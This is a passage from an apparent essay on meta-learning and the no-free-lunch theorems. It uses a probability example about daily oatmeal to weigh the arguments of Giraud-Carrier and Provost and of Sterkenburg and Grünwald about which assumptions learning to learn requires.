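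The averaging argument also applies to learning to learn. Suppose the person eating oatmeal has two rules, one that predicts the same as yesterday and one that predicts the opposite. On the third morning, they use whichever rule would have been right on the second. This procedure is a very simple meta-learner, since it uses experience to choose how to learn. It is also a way to base guesses on earlier days, so it is one of the 128 methods and is right half the time if every sequence is equally likely.

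### What learning to learn has to assume

In 2005, Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost replied to the theorems by distinguishing two assumptions. The weak one is that some learning problems are more likely to occur than others. The strong one is that we know, at least roughly, which problems are more likely. Giraud-Carrier (2008) connects the strong assumption with the fact that people usually develop an algorithm for a certain class of problems without ever defining that class. Giraud-Carrier and Provost argued that learning to learn needs only the weak assumption, because a meta-learner can find out from experience which problems are common.

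The oatmeal example supports them up to a point. Let p be the probability that each day's oatmeal is like the previous day's. The rule "same as yesterday" is right with probability p, so it does well at p = 0.9 and badly at p = 0.1. On the third morning, the meta-learner is right if the quality stayed the same both times or changed both times, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.82 whether p is 0.9 or 0.1, and it is above 1/2 for every p except 1/2. The meta-learner benefits whether quality tends to last or to alternate, and it does not need that information in advance.

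But the formula also assumes that p is constant. Suppose the quality stays the same with probability 0.9 from the first day to the second, and 0.1 from the second to the third. The meta-learner is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, much worse than guessing. The eight sequences are again not equally likely, so the weak assumption is true but does not help. Learning to learn also requires that past problems be a reliable guide to future ones.

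Later work often makes this requirement explicit. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, Liu and Guyon (2021) ask when a system that recommends algorithms can in some sense defeat the no-free-lunch theorem, and they assume that all tasks come independently from one fixed distribution. *Do you believe in induction?*, a summary of a workshop talk by Provost, acknowledges that success on the last hundred learning problems may be no guide to the next one, and that anyone who expects it to continue is relying on induction.

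### Explanation or stopping point

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Giraud-Carrier and Provost concede too much by accepting that learning needs a general assumption about the world. They draw on Elliott Sober's argument that every inductive inference requires some assumption, but it does not follow that there is one assumption every inference requires, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is everyone's mother. They add that many learning algorithms take a model as input as well as data, such as the prior probabilities a Bayesian learner needs. Learning theory can show that such an algorithm does well if the model is right.

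In meta-learning, meta-training supplies the meta-parameters, which play a similar role for the inner run. Meta-training in turn relies on the assumptions built into its tasks and network design. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the local view could lead to an endless regress, in which each assumption needs another inference to support it. Samir Okasha finds this less troubling than basing all inductive reasoning on one enormous assumption that nobody can test.

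This regress is about justification, however, and an explanation can succeed without settling it. Dry grass can explain why a fire spread, even if nobody was justified in assuming beforehand that the grass was dry. Similarly, if p was 0.9 on both occasions, that explains why the meta-learner was right 82% of the time rather than half the time, even if nobody knew p and no earlier learner was suited to oatmeal.

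The weak assumption that the problems are not all equally likely can therefore be part of an explanation of fit, but it is too vague to be the whole explanation. It is true both in the case where the meta-learner was right 82% of the time and in the case where it was right 18% of the time. To explain the success, we must also identify which regularity the problems shared and how the learner came to depend on it.

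The weak assumption is only a stopping point if someone asks why the world contains any lasting regularities at all. Scientists can often explain one regularity by another, such as the seasons by the Earth's orbit and tilt, but the second regularity then needs explaining too. For this question, the series is therefore like the chain of borrowed sugar. There may be no answer that avoids this, but that would not affect the explanation of the weight of 0.643, which assumes that there are steep and shallow tasks and derives the weight from their proportions.
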